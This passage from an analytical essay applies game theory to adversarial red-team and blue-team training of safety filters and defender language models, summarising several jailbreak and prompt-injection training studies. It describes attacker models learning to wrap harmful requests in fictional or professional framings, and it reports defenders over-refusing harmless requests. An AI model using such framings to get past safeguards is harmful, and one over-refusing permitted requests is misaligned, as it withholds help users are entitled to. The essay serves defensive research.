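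2. After each time step, the player moves Q(x, u) part of the way towards c + β · min Q(x′, v), where c is the cost it just paid, x′ is the new state and the minimum is over its next actions v.
3. At the end of the phase, the player lists every policy whose estimated cost is within a tolerance δ of the lowest in every state. If its current policy is on the list, the player keeps it. Otherwise it keeps the policy anyway with probability λ, the inertia, and switches to a random policy from the list with probability 1 − λ.
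4. The players reset their estimates and start the next phase.

Since the policies are constant within a phase, each player faces a stationary problem, and a standard result guarantees that the estimates converge if the phase is long enough. The random actions are necessary because a player can't estimate how well an action works without trying it. Likewise, a window in a red-team exercise gives no information about an attack family that nobody used in it.

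Inertia deals with the separate problem of all players revising their policies at the same moment. Suppose two engineers need to use the same log format, but one uses X and the other Y. Each one's best reply is to switch, so without inertia they swap formats forever. With λ = 0.5, each phase has a 50% chance that exactly one of them switches, so they agree after two phases on average.

### The theorem and the games outside it

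The convergence theorem requires the game to be weakly acyclic, counting only best replies by one player at a time as improving moves. It also requires that the players can reach every state from every other, and that ρ and δ are positive but small enough. Under these conditions, Arslan and Yüksel prove three things:

- For any error probability ε, there is a phase length such that, if every phase is at least that long, the policies form an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε in every phase from some point on.
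- If the phases grow without limit, that probability tends to one.
- If each phase also exceeds a certain finite minimum length of its own, the policies settle on a single equilibrium for good, with probability one.

The argument assumes that the estimates are accurate. From any starting point, some path of at most L best replies leads to an equilibrium. Because of inertia, there is always some chance p that only the right player moves at each step of that path. The chance that the players haven't reached an equilibrium after m · L phases is therefore at most (1 − p)^m, which shrinks to zero as m grows. Once they reach one, every player's policy is on that player's own list, so nobody moves again.

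The three-filter game has no pure equilibrium, so no path can end at one. Inertia doesn't stop the teams from cycling, because once they are in the loop only one team at a time has a reason to move, the red team after a patch and the blue team after a new attack. With inertia of 0.5, each move takes two phases on average, so a full cycle of six moves takes an average of twelve phases instead of six. The teams would keep cycling even if every phase were long enough for perfect estimates.

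Arslan and Yüksel also give a second algorithm, in which a player compares its current policy with one random alternative per phase and switches, subject to inertia, if the alternative is better. It converges in a strictly larger class of games, because a player can leave a cycle of best replies by switching to a policy that is better than its current one but not the best reply. A blue team using this algorithm could switch from F1 to the compromise filter F4. But the red team would then have no reason to abandon A2, so the blue team would gain by switching to F2, and the loop would resume.

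Games without a pure equilibrium have a weaker guarantee. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* describes an earlier result that variants of the algorithm lead play into a minimal set of policies closed under best replies, though play may cycle within the set. In the three-filter game without F4, that set consists of the six pairings of filter and attack that form the loop, out of nine possible pairings.

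### How long a window should be

The theorem establishes that a sufficient phase length exists but doesn't give its value. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* derives bounds on both the length and the number of phases in terms of the game's parameters. The quantities in its analysis include how rarely play reaches the least-visited situations and how quickly the effect of the starting point fades.

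Rare kinds of attack matter in a red-team window for the same reason. If a frozen attacker uses one family of attacks in 1% of its attempts, a window of 1,000 attempts contains about ten examples of it. If the filter misses three of the ten, its true miss rate for that family could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The blue team would know very little about that rate, even though the overall miss rate would look precise.

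The same work tests the algorithm on a small grid, where one player controls vertical movement, the other controls horizontal movement, and both lose a point per step until they reach the goal. Longer and more numerous phases made convergence to equilibrium more likely. Because the players share a goal, the test is not evidence about opponents. When a second part of the analysis replaces the table of estimates with a linear model, play converges to policies that are best replies according to the model's estimates, which may differ from true best replies. A blue team whose classifier can represent only some decision rules may likewise miss the true best reply to the red team.

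These results assume that all players change policy at agreed times. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* removes the assumption by keeping the learning rate constant. In the original algorithm, the learning rate falls with each visit, so old observations keep a large weight. Suppose a player estimates a value by plain averaging, and the opponent changes after 500 observations. After another 100, the outdated data still make up 83% of the average. With a constant learning rate of 0.05, their weight would be about 0.6%. However, the estimate would never stop fluctuating, and at this rate it would be about as noisy as an average of 39 observations.

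Players can then choose their own revision times, and inertia helps by creating stretches in which nobody changes policy. Play is at equilibrium with high probability if the players choose suitable parameters, but this guarantee still covers only weakly acyclic games. So the two sides don't need a common window, but each has to keep its policy long enough for the other to learn about it.

If a window is too short, some of the learner's data come from an earlier version of the opponent, so the learner responds to a mixture that nobody plays. In the theory above, a longer window's only drawback is the extra time, because each phase aims for an exact best reply. Lengthening the window is sound advice in a weakly acyclic game, but in a cyclic game exact best replies keep the cycle going, and in the digit test by Balcan and colleagues, more fitting per round made the classifier less robust. A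 blue team rarely knows which kind of game it is in, so it can't use the theorem to choose the right window length.

Long windows can also lead to overfitting. If the frozen attacker tends to open its requests in a particular way, the filter may learn to block that opening instead of the harmful content. Testing on held-out attacks from the same attacker won't reveal the problem, because they open the same way. The false-alarm rate might reveal it if the harmless data include innocent requests with the same opening.

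### Windows of ten steps

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained two language models in alternating windows of N = 10 steps. The attacker learned while the defender's weights stayed fixed, then the defender learned while the attacker's stayed fixed. The defender was a chat model that had to refuse harmful requests itself, without a separate filter.

In each attacker step, the attacker makes eight attempts at the same harmful goal, and a judge model scores each result from 0 to 1. If r is an attempt's score, μ the average of the eight and σ their standard deviation, the update makes the attempt more or less likely in proportion to

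(r − μ) / σ

The defender's updates have the same form. Half of its training requests are harmless and reward helpful answers, which stops it from refusing everything.

If all eight attempts get the same score, they provide no training signal. An attacker that always fails therefore gains nothing from a window in which the defender is frozen, even though its problem is stationary. When both models started untrained, the defender dominated because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore trained the attacker alone first.

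The table shows results for a defender with 7 billion parameters. The first three rows give attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests, and the last two give the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the defender answered.

| | Before training | Trained against a 7B attacker | Trained against a 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attack success | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
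| WildJailbreak, attack success | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN, attack success | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless answered | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |
| XSTest, harmless answered | 95.6% | 95.6% | 93.6% |

The larger attacker produced a safer defender, but that defender left 11.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests unanswered, up from 0.8% before training. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as preserving compliance. Ordinary traffic contains fewer requests that look suspicious, so the defender would leave a smaller share of harmless requests unanswered in use. Still, part of the safety gain probably comes from a stricter threshold. Each column comes from a single training run.

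A separate test of window length compared N = 10 with N = 1 over three runs of 300 steps each. Average attack success was 4.9% with ten-step windows and 6.0% with one-step windows on HarmBench, 21.8% and 22.9% on WildJailbreak, and 22.9% and 28.2% on DAN. These gaps are all smaller than the standard deviation between runs, so there is little evidence that window length mattered in this range. Starting with an untrained attacker raised attack success more on average, to 32.1% on WildJailbreak, although the runs varied widely. The test did not cover windows of hundreds of steps, where overfitting to one opponent should be worse.

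The two models' rewards fluctuated and then levelled off after about 500 steps. Over training, the attacker had narrowed its repertoire until it presented almost every request as research for a thriller or crime novel, so the apparent convergence may mean only that the defender had learned to handle that one framing. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that this is why the defender remained weak on DAN, whose attacks look different. They chose the version of the defender from when the attack reward levelled off, reasoning that further training risked overfitting to the narrow attacker.

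To make the attacker more varied, they also rewarded randomness in its choice of words. Some attacks then used new settings, such as documentaries or training courses, but nearly all still wrapped the harmful request in a fictional or professional scenario. The reward also lowered the attacker's success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. A second method, which rebalances the updates to keep the randomness steady, left the main strategy unchanged.

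### Updating both sides at once

Two other methods never freeze the opponent. Self-RedTeam, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the same weights for attacker and defender in a zero-sum game, so every update changes both sides. AdvGame, the method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, keeps two separate models but updates both in every iteration. The attacker rewrites a request in two ways, and the defender answers each version twice. A judge model picks the better answer to each version and the better of the two rewrites, and the attacker and defender learn from these preferences.

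AdvGame rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so the attacker searches for both misses and false alarms. The game is not zero-sum, because an attacker that received the opposite of the defender's reward could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a proper refusal nor a helpful answer.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* criticises sequential alternation, in which one side trains at length before the other responds. It argues that alternating optimisation is inefficient and potentially unstable, citing a general textbook on numerical optimisation, and that joint training better resembles deployment, where the attack surface shifts as models change. Its example of sequential alternation is a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues that freezes each side in turn for two iterations and retrains the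 defender from scratch each time.

The argument is weak as a general claim about stability, because in the xy game simultaneous steps spiral outward while alternating steps stay bounded. The main experiments also include no run with sequential alternation. The closest comparison teaches the attacker only the correct output format, then freezes it throughout training. Freezing it raised attack success from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench, from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak and from 10.3% to 15.0% on DAN. So training the attacker helps, at least on two of the three benchmarks. But the frozen attacker was weak and never learned, so these results are poor evidence about an attacker that learns in every other window.

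Another experiment bears more directly on moving targets. AdvGame normally generates its training data with a moving average of each model's weights. When the latest versions of the models generated the data instead, attack success rose to 19.9% on HarmBench and 49.5% on WildJailbreak, a far larger effect than freezing the attacker had. One explanation in the paper is that the models overfit to recent changes. A moving average is somewhat like a soft window because the opponent still changes, but more slowly. The experiment can't isolate the effect of a slower opponent, because the average also smooths the learner's own answers.

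AdvGame's 4.7% on HarmBench is not directly comparable with the 4.7% that Bullwinkel and colleagues reached by ten-step alternation, because different judges produced the two figures. The same defender model scored 31.6% before training in AdvGame's evaluation and 18.8% in the other. Relative to those starting points, AdvGame cut attack success by about 85% and alternation by about 75%. The training data and learning algorithms also differ, so we can't attribute this gap to the schedule.

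GRPO, the learning rule that compares attempts within a group, was unstable in AdvGame's joint training, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found it stable. Freezing the opponent for a window may not explain the difference, since their one-step runs were stable too.

In AdvGame's equilibrium analysis, the defender's best answer to each prompt doesn't depend on the attacker, so the target is stationary. This result relies on letting the answer depend on whether the original request was harmful. The real defender sees only the rewritten prompt and has to infer whether the request behind it was harmful. Suppose that chemists and attackers both use a certain wording. If 1% of the people who use it are attackers, the defender should probably answer, and if half of them are, it probably shouldn't. The target therefore moves when attackers change how often they use the wording.

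### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam has attracted a more basic criticism. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, argue that a model playing both roles can drift into self-consistency, where it avoids attacking itself in ways that would force the defence to improve. Let r be the defender's reward, y the attack, z the answer and π the probability that the model produces a text. The combined update then follows the average of

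r · [∇ log π(z | y) − ∇ log π(y)]

If the defence holds, r is positive, and the update makes the safe answer more likely and the failed attack less likely. A separate attacker would also learn to drop failed attacks, but here both changes act on the same weights, so a step meant to improve the defence also alters how the model attacks.

In the xy game, making both sides share one parameter stops training entirely. If x = y = θ, the classifier's step is −ηθ and the attacker's is +ηθ, so the steps cancel and θ stays at its starting value, even though the only equilibrium is at zero. A language model has billions of weights and receives different instructions for each role, so it can behave differently in the two roles and the cancellation need not be complete. Experiments are needed to determine whether real training stagnates.

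La Malfa and colleagues tested a version with a frozen base model and a separate small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, for each role. They sent 100 attacks from each attacker to the same untrained model. With 3 billion parameters, attackers with their own adapter succeeded 35% of the time and Self-RedTeam's attackers 18%. With 7 billion, the rates were 24% and 9%. When each method's attackers faced the other method's defenders, the attackers with adapters succeeded 17% of the time at the smaller size and 18% at the larger, while Self-RedTeam's succeeded 6% of the time at both.

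These results support the claim that sharing weights weakens the attacker, but they don't isolate the cause. The new method separates the roles and also trains small adapters instead of all the weights. Its attacks are also much longer, averaging 233 tokens against 59 for the 3-billion-parameter models.

On defence, the advantage disappears as the models grow:

| Attack success | Self-RedTeam, 3B | Separate adapters, 3B | Self-RedTeam, 14B | Separate adapters, 14B |
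|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 15.6% | 8.8% | 5.6% | 9.3% |
| WildJailbreak | 88.5% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| DAN | 60.3% | 32.0% | 46.7% | 44.6% |

Perhaps larger models can keep the two roles apart within one set of weights. AdvGame gives another estimate of how much separating the roles helps. One of its variants is close to Self-RedTeam but uses two models and drops the zero-sum reward. Compared with Self-RedTeam, this variant lowered attack success from 16.8% to 14.9% on HarmBench and from 41.1% to 22.3% on WildJailbreak. The full method lowered it to 4.7% and 8.5%, respectively, so most of the improvement on HarmBench came from something other than separating the roles.

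*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* adds an objection that doesn't depend on training dynamics. A model that can write harmful attacks when given the right instructions is unsafe to deploy as the defender. Separate models or removable adapters avoid this problem because the owner can deploy the defender without the attacker.

La Malfa and colleagues also prove that always refusing can be an equilibrium of Self-RedTeam's game. They assume that an unsafe answer earns the defender −1, a safe answer earns at least 0, and a refusal always earns exactly 0. If the attacker sends only prompts to which no answer earns more than 0, the defender can't do better than refuse. The attacker can't push a refusing defender below 0, so neither gains by changing strategy. An ideal defender that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones is also in equilibrium with this attacker and earns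 the same reward. The game's payoff therefore doesn't distinguish a useful model from a useless one, because the attacker never sends the harmless requests on which they differ.

The proof depends on there being no penalty for refusing a harmless request. If the penalty were 0.5, the attacker could gain 0.5 each time by sending harmless requests to the refusing defender, and the defender would do better to answer them. Self-RedTeam also draws half of its starting requests from harmless ones, so the attacker can't avoid them. In La Malfa and colleagues' own measurements, the 7-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model answered 99.2% of harmless WildJailbreak requests and 88.8% of those in XSTest, so training did not end in the always-refuse equilibrium.

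The result was less reassuring with a different base model. In the AdvGame paper's tests, Llama 3.1 trained with Self-RedTeam answered only 72.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, down from 98.8%. AdvGame's own method did slightly worse, at 69.9%, even though it uses two models and rewards helpful answers to harmless requests. Over-refusal on this scale can evidently occur without shared weights.

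Other methods change the number of roles or models. MAGIC, which La Malfa and colleagues describe as a decoupled method, gives attacker and defender separate full sets of weights. TriPlay-RL adds a third role, an evaluator, to stabilise training. If the evaluator also learns, the scores change along with the opponent, so giving either side a stationary target would require freezing both the opponent and the evaluator for the window.

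## Training against the strongest reply instead of the latest attack

With windows, the blue team's target stays fixed for a while and then jumps. A worst-case loss avoids these jumps because it already includes the attacker's best reply to whatever the blue team does.

### A loss that includes the reply

Let θ stand for the classifier's adjustable parameters and l(a, θ) for its loss when the attacker uses attack a, including the cost of false alarms. For a stated set of attacks S, the worst-case loss is

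L(θ) = max over a in S of l(a, θ)

The function L(θ) stays fixed as long as S and the harmless traffic don't change, even though the strongest attack changes with θ. Two teams that evaluate the same filter a year apart should therefore get the same L(θ), whatever attacks were popular in between.

In the three-filter game, the worst case is 90% for each specialist and 40% for F4. A blue team that minimises L therefore picks F4 in its first update and has no reason to switch.

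Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on a loss of this kind in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They took the largest loss that any allowed change to each item could cause, then averaged over all items. This lets the attacker choose separately for each item, which can raise the worst case a great deal. F4 misses 40% of every attack family, so its worst case is 40% if the attacker must use one family for all harmful requests. If the attacker can try all three families on each request and the misses are independent, the worst case is 78% (1 − 0.6³).

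### The gradient of a maximum

A blue team can't compare every possible filter when θ contains millions of numbers, so it has to follow the gradient of L. This might seem to require knowing how the attacker's choice shifts as θ changes. Danskin's theorem, which dates from 1967, makes that unnecessary in most cases. It requires that S be compact (for a set of numerical changes, closed and bounded), that l be differentiable in θ for every attack, and that this gradient vary continuously with both θ and the attack. If exactly one attack a* achieves the maximum, then

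∇L(θ) = ∇l(a*, θ)

where the gradient on the right treats a* as a constant.

We can check this on the curved game from earlier, f(x, y) = (k/2)x² + xy − (k/2)y². The attacker's best reply is y = x/k. Substituting it gives L(x) = ½(k + 1/k)x², which has slope (k + 1/k)x. If we hold y fixed, the slope of f in x is kx + y, which at y = x/k is also (k + 1/k)x. The shift in the attacker's reply does not affect the slope because, at a maximum, a small change in y has no first-order effect on the loss.

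A round of training on L is therefore much like a round of plain alternation, except that the blue team makes a smaller update. With k = 0.5, a gradient step of size 0.1 takes x to 0.75x, so repeated rounds approach the equilibrium, whereas full refits diverge from it. The gradient at a* is reliable only near the current θ, but a full refit keeps using a* after other attacks have become stronger.

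This also explains the result of the digit test by Balcan and colleagues. Alternating training matched their closed-form remedy when it took one gradient step per round, but did worse when it took more. Their formula gives the exact strongest attack on the current model, so the first step against that attack is a gradient step on the worst-case loss. Any further steps in the same round use an attack computed before the model changed.

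### Ties between attacks

If several attacks tie for strongest, L has a kink. The slope of L in a direction h is then the largest of the slopes of the loss against each tied attack, so a step lowers L only if it lowers the loss against all of them.

Mądry and colleagues didn't account for this when they stated, as a corollary, that stepping against the gradient at any one strongest attack lowers L. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, where the step raises L whatever the learning rate. Mądry and colleagues had shown that a step along the gradient raises L and inferred that the opposite step lowers it, which doesn't follow at a kink.

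This happens in the filter game if F4 isn't available and the blue team chooses at random among the other three filters, with adjustable probabilities. If it uses F1 two-thirds of the time and F2 one-third, A2 and A3 each get through 63% of the time and A1 gets through 23%. A gradient step against A2 shifts probability from F1 to F2. Each percentage point shifted lowers misses on A2 by 0.8 points but raises misses on A3 by 0.4, so the worst case gets worse however small the step. A gradient step against A3 shifts probability from F2 to F3, which also raises misses on A2. Averaging the two steps shifts probability from F1 to F3 and lowers both miss rates. If the blue team continues until A1 gets through as often as A2 and A3, it uses each filter a third of the time and has a worst case of 50%, the lowest possible with these three filters.

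Latorre and colleagues' remedy also uses several attacks. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), it approximates the direction of steepest descent with a finite set of attacks. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, it raised robustness faster early in training than the usual method did. But the usual method performed better on one common type of network, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory can't explain why.

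The convex case suggests a partial answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a version of Danskin's theorem in which the gradient at any one of the tied attacks is a valid subgradient, the slope of a line that touches L from below. A short enough step against a subgradient brings θ closer to the best value, even if it raises the loss. In the example, a small shift from F1 to F2 makes the worst case slightly worse but moves the mixture closer to equal thirds. The red team then finds A3, and the next step corrects the excess. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so this argument is only suggestive for them.

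### How much faster the attacker has to be

Finding the strongest attack again for every small classifier update takes a lot of compute, so in practice the attacker may take only a few steps for each classifier step. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) analyses this case by setting the attacker's step size to γ times the classifier's. For small steps, this is nearly the same as taking γ attacker steps for each classifier step.

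The goal in their analysis is a local minimax point. At such a point, the attacker can't gain from a small change, and the classifier can't gain from one either once the attacker has adjusted in response. Take one of their examples,

f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y²

at the point (0, 0). Against an attacker frozen at y = 0, the loss is −x², so the classifier gains by moving in either direction. But if the attacker replies, its best choice is y = 2.5x and the loss becomes 5.25x², so the classifier does best to stay. The point is a local minimax point but not a Nash equilibrium, and a blue team that trained in a long window against the frozen attacker would move away from it.

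With very small gradient steps, the pair converges to (0, 0) if the attacker's relative speed, γ, is above 1, orbits it if γ is exactly 1, and moves away if γ is below 1. Changing the first term to −kx² raises the threshold from 1 to k, provided that the coupling is strong enough for (0, 0) to remain a minimax point. So no single speed ratio is enough for every game. Jin and colleagues prove this in general, and also prove that a fixed ratio can make training settle at points that are not minimax.

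As γ grows without limit, the points where training can settle are exactly the local minimax points, except in degenerate cases where the loss is flat in some direction for the attacker. *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (2023) shows that in these cases gradient training avoids some minimax points even when the two speeds differ. Flat directions are probably common in red-teaming, since many rewordings of an attack work equally well.

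A stronger result holds if the attacker finds an attack within ε of the maximum in every round. Jin and colleagues bound how far the classifier is from a stationary point of L, where small changes to θ no longer help. They measure this distance by the squared slope of a smoothed version of L. Its expected value at a round chosen at random from the T rounds is at most the sum of a term proportional to 1/√T and a term proportional to ε.

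In the xy game, if the attacker's y is limited to the range from −1 to 1, the worst-case loss is |x|. Classifier steps of size η bring x to within η of zero and keep it there, because the attacker switches sides as soon as x changes sign. If both sides take small steps, x and y orbit instead of settling. The guarantee covers only settling, so the classifier may reach a stationary point and still be a poor filter.

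### The slower side leads

When the attacker is much faster than the filter, the filter is in effect the leader, meaning that it commits first and the attacker then plays a best response. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) study how speed relates to leadership in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* They divide time into epochs, in which the slower side updates once and the faster side then updates τ times. If τ is large, the faster side nearly reaches its best response before the slower side moves again. The slower side therefore does best to anticipate that response, as a leader would.

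One of their examples is a spam filter. If the filter stays unchanged for months, spammers should write whatever gets past it. If it retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their emails only once a week, beating the current filter does them little good, so they should choose emails that will do well after the retraining.

Zrnic and colleagues analyse a method for a filter that adapts more slowly than its attackers. The method needs no knowledge of the attackers' goals. It deploys a slightly altered filter, observes the loss after the attackers have adapted, and uses that loss to adjust θ. If the loss after adaptation is convex in θ, the average excess loss over the best possible filter shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4) over T epochs. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many epochs, and each epoch must last until the attackers have almost fully adapted. The simulations ran for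 50,000 epochs, which would be infeasible with human red-teamers.

A fixed τ is enough if the attackers improve by gradient steps on a suitably curved loss and start each epoch where they stopped in the previous one. If they started from an arbitrary point each time, the errors from their incomplete replies would not average out. This is a reason to keep improving the same attacker during training, even though a final test calls for a fresh one.

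Zrnic and colleagues show that if a filter adapts faster than its attackers, and the attackers learn to anticipate its retraining, average losses approach those of the game in which the attackers move first.

### Why a defender may prefer to follow

In a zero-sum game, following is never worse than leading. This is the min-max inequality:

max over a of min over θ of l(a, θ) ≤ min over θ of max over a of l(a, θ)

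On the left, the attacker commits first and the filter responds; on the right, the order is reversed. The inequality holds because, for any attack a′ and any filter θ′, the smallest loss any filter can achieve against a′ is at most l(a′, θ′), which is at most the largest loss any attack can cause against θ′. Since this is true for every a′ and θ′, it is also true for the best choice on each side. The two quantities are equal only if the game has a Nash equilibrium in the strategies being compared.

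In the filter game with F4 available, the left side of the inequality is 0.1 and the right side is 0.4. A blue team that always responds after learning the attack can use the matching specialist each time. An attacker can remove this advantage by choosing among the three families at random, which makes F4 the best reply again.

The figure of 0.1 also leaves out the attacks that succeed before each patch, so following the latest attack is worthwhile only if the blue team patches quickly enough, as in the earlier calculation for the loop.

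Outside zero-sum games, both sides can prefer the attackers to lead. In an example from Zrnic and colleagues, a linear model predicts an outcome from people's features, and people can shift their features by up to a budget B to get a higher prediction. Suppose B = 2, the true coefficient vector has length 1 and there is no noise. If the model leads, people use the whole budget, the model's loss is 0.4 and people gain 0.4. If people lead, they shift by only 1, because a larger shift would make the retrained model rely so little on those features that they would gain less. The model's loss is then 0.25 and people gain 0.5.

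Their second example is closer to a safety filter, since only people who should be rejected manipulate their features. The classifier is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Neither side ever does worse when the manipulators lead. In simulations with B = 2, both sides did clearly better with the manipulators leading when 10% or 50% of the population deserved approval, but the advantage disappeared in the long run when 90% did. Most traffic to a deployed safety filter is harmless, so its owner may gain little from letting attackers lead.

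The manipulators in these examples also hold back because they care about how they will do after retraining. An attacker who needs only one dangerous answer has no reason to hold back, and no later patch can undo the breach. For a filter against biological weapons, it seems much safer to lead and plan for the strongest reply.

### What a weak search hides

Planning for the strongest reply requires finding it, and any attack the red team finds gives only a lower bound on L(θ). If the red team in the filter game knows only A1, it estimates F1's worst case as 10% instead of the true 90%, and the blue team selects F1. Knowing any two of the three attacks would be enough for the blue team to select F4.

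Mądry and colleagues measured how badly a weak search can mislead. They trained networks on CIFAR10 in three ways and allowed attacks to change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. One kind of attack took a single gradient step, while the stronger kind took several. The table gives the accuracy of their smaller network:

| Training | Unaltered images | One-step attack | 7-step attack | 20-step attack |
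|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| One-step attacks | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Multi-step attacks | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |

The network trained on one-step attacks was more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones, which suggests it had learned to exploit the attack's pattern. Its estimated worst-case performance was excellent, but it failed completely in the true worst case. Training on the stronger attacks gave real but limited robustness and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 13 points.

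A weak search also damages the training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that the gradient can be misleading if it is taken at an attack far from the strongest one. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply, because their search is approximate and their networks are not smooth. They rely instead on the steady fall in the loss on attacked images during training. But *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) notes that training is difficult to monitor without a measure of how well the search has solved its problem.

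The best evidence that Mądry and colleagues searched adequately for strong attacks comes from repeating the search. For each of several images, they started the multi-step attack from 100,000 random points. The attacks ended in different places but reached similar losses, so a much stronger attack of the same kind is probably hard to find. This is less certain for written attacks on a safety filter, where a new family of attacks may work far better than any rewording of an old one.

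Even a perfect search covers only the stated set. The handwritten-digit network in the same work was trained for pixel changes of up to 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply for slightly larger changes. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) likewise claims robustness from adversarial training only for the kind of change used in training.

Training against a strong attacker can also fail when the classifier is too small. When Mądry and colleagues trained low-capacity networks against multi-step attacks, the networks learned to predict the same class for every input. A safety filter that failed this way would block every request or none.

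### An attacker that kept improving

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI ran a test of this kind on a language model in *IH-Challenge*. When messages conflict, the model has to obey the higher-priority one, such as a system message that forbids it to reveal a PIN. Short programs grade the answers, which keeps labelling errors rare.

At each training step, an attacker model with frozen weights had a limited number of tries to find a message that would defeat the current defender. The defender was then updated once against what the attacker found. Each update is roughly a small step to reduce the worst-case loss, since the search only approximates the strongest attack. The trained defender, GPT-5-Mini-R, resisted 94.1% of attacks on average across 16 benchmarks, up from 84.1% before training. On an internal set of fixed prompt-injection attacks, which hide instructions in material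 that the model reads, its score rose from 44% to 100%.

The training data also included harmless requests that the attacker rewrote to look forbidden, and refusing one counted as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these requests out, average robustness rose further, to 95.7%. But the score for avoiding unnecessary refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A worst-case loss that counted only successful attacks would have ranked the less useful model higher.

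Guo and colleagues then froze GPT-5-Mini-R and used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against it, starting from a version of GPT-5 without safety guardrails. The attacker's success rate began low and rose gradually throughout training. When an output monitor also checked the defender's answers for violations, the attacker succeeded less often on all three types of task and improved significantly more slowly. Since the defender's weights never changed, the success rate rose because the attacker got better at finding attacks that worked. An evaluation that stopped early would have underestimated the worst-case loss.

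In a separate test, 127 paid red-teamers refined their attacks over many attempts, with a bounty for those who succeeded:

| Defender | Average attempts per task | Success rate | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini, before training | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with output monitor | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

People tried harder against the trained model and still succeeded less often, so the training helped. Some of the monitor's apparent benefit may come from people attacking it fewer times, though the success rate per attempt also fell.

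The monitor is the part of this system that most resembles a safety classifier, and tests with fixed attacks understated its value. On the fixed benchmarks, adding safeguards to GPT-5-Mini-R improved robustness slightly at best and reduced capability by more. A team that relied on those benchmarks would probably have left the monitor out, even though it helped against both the learning attacker and the human red-teamers.

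## Adding every past attack to the training data

Most blue teams add each round's successful attacks to the training data and retrain the classifier on everything collected so far, which is simpler than minimising a worst-case loss. The target is then a growing mixture of stored attacks. Each stored attack stays the same, whereas a saved attacker could search again after every patch.

If every round adds the same number of attacks, round t supplies 1/t of all the attacks so far and changes the mixture by at most that share. Round 2 can change half of it, and round 20 only 5%. The target therefore gets closer to stationary with each round, but it may never settle, because the sum of these shares, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, grows without limit.

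A nearly stationary target also doesn't guarantee a nearly stationary classifier. In the two-family game, suppose the log holds equal numbers of A and B and the filter watches A. The red team uses B, which makes B slightly more common in the log, so the retrained filter watches B. The red team then uses A, which evens out the log, and the filter goes back to A. After a hundred rounds, each new batch changes the mixture by only 1%, but the filter still switches families every round and the latest attack always succeeds.

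Accumulating attacks works better when a good compromise exists. In the three-filter game, a blue team that keeps its log selects the compromise filter F4 once it has logged each of the three attacks. If the red team then uses A1 twice more, the log makes F1 the best choice again, until an attack with A2 exposes F1's weakness and the blue team returns to F4.

### Three rounds with an ideal red team

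Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, analyse how far accumulated data can lower a classifier's error. Error here means the share of all items that the classifier gets wrong, so it includes both misses and false alarms. They assume that some perfect classifier exists, which rules out conflicts like the one in the two-family game. Each round has three steps:

1. The blue team fits a classifier whose error on the current training mixture is at most ε.
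2. The red team finds everything that this classifier gets wrong, in the proportions in which those items really occur.
3. The blue team forms the next mixture, with equal weight on the original data and on each round's set of errors so far.

The goal is an error rate far below ε across the full range of items. A filter with a 5% error rate could still be useless if most dangerous requests fall within that 5%.

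Suppose the blue team fits every mixture perfectly. No classifier then repeats an earlier one's mistake, so their sets of errors don't overlap. At most 1/α non-overlapping sets can each cover more than a share α of all items, so at most 20 classifiers can have an error above 5%. The latest classifier could be one of them. A team that picked one saved classifier at random would need 400 rounds to be 95% sure of an error of 5% or less. A majority vote needs only three classifiers to be right every time, because at most one of them misclassifies any given item.

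Real learners make some errors on their training mixture. The second mixture has two equal parts, so an overall error of ε allows an error of up to 2ε on either part. The second classifier can therefore repeat a share of up to 2ε of the first one's mistakes. The third mixture has three parts, which allows up to 3ε on each. The vote fails only where two classifiers are wrong together, so if the original data match the full range of items, its error is at most

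ε · 2ε + ε · 3ε + 2ε · 3ε = 11ε²

Three rounds reduce the error from order ε to order ε². The bound is 2.75% when ε = 5%, but 11% when ε = 10%, which is no improvement on a single classifier.

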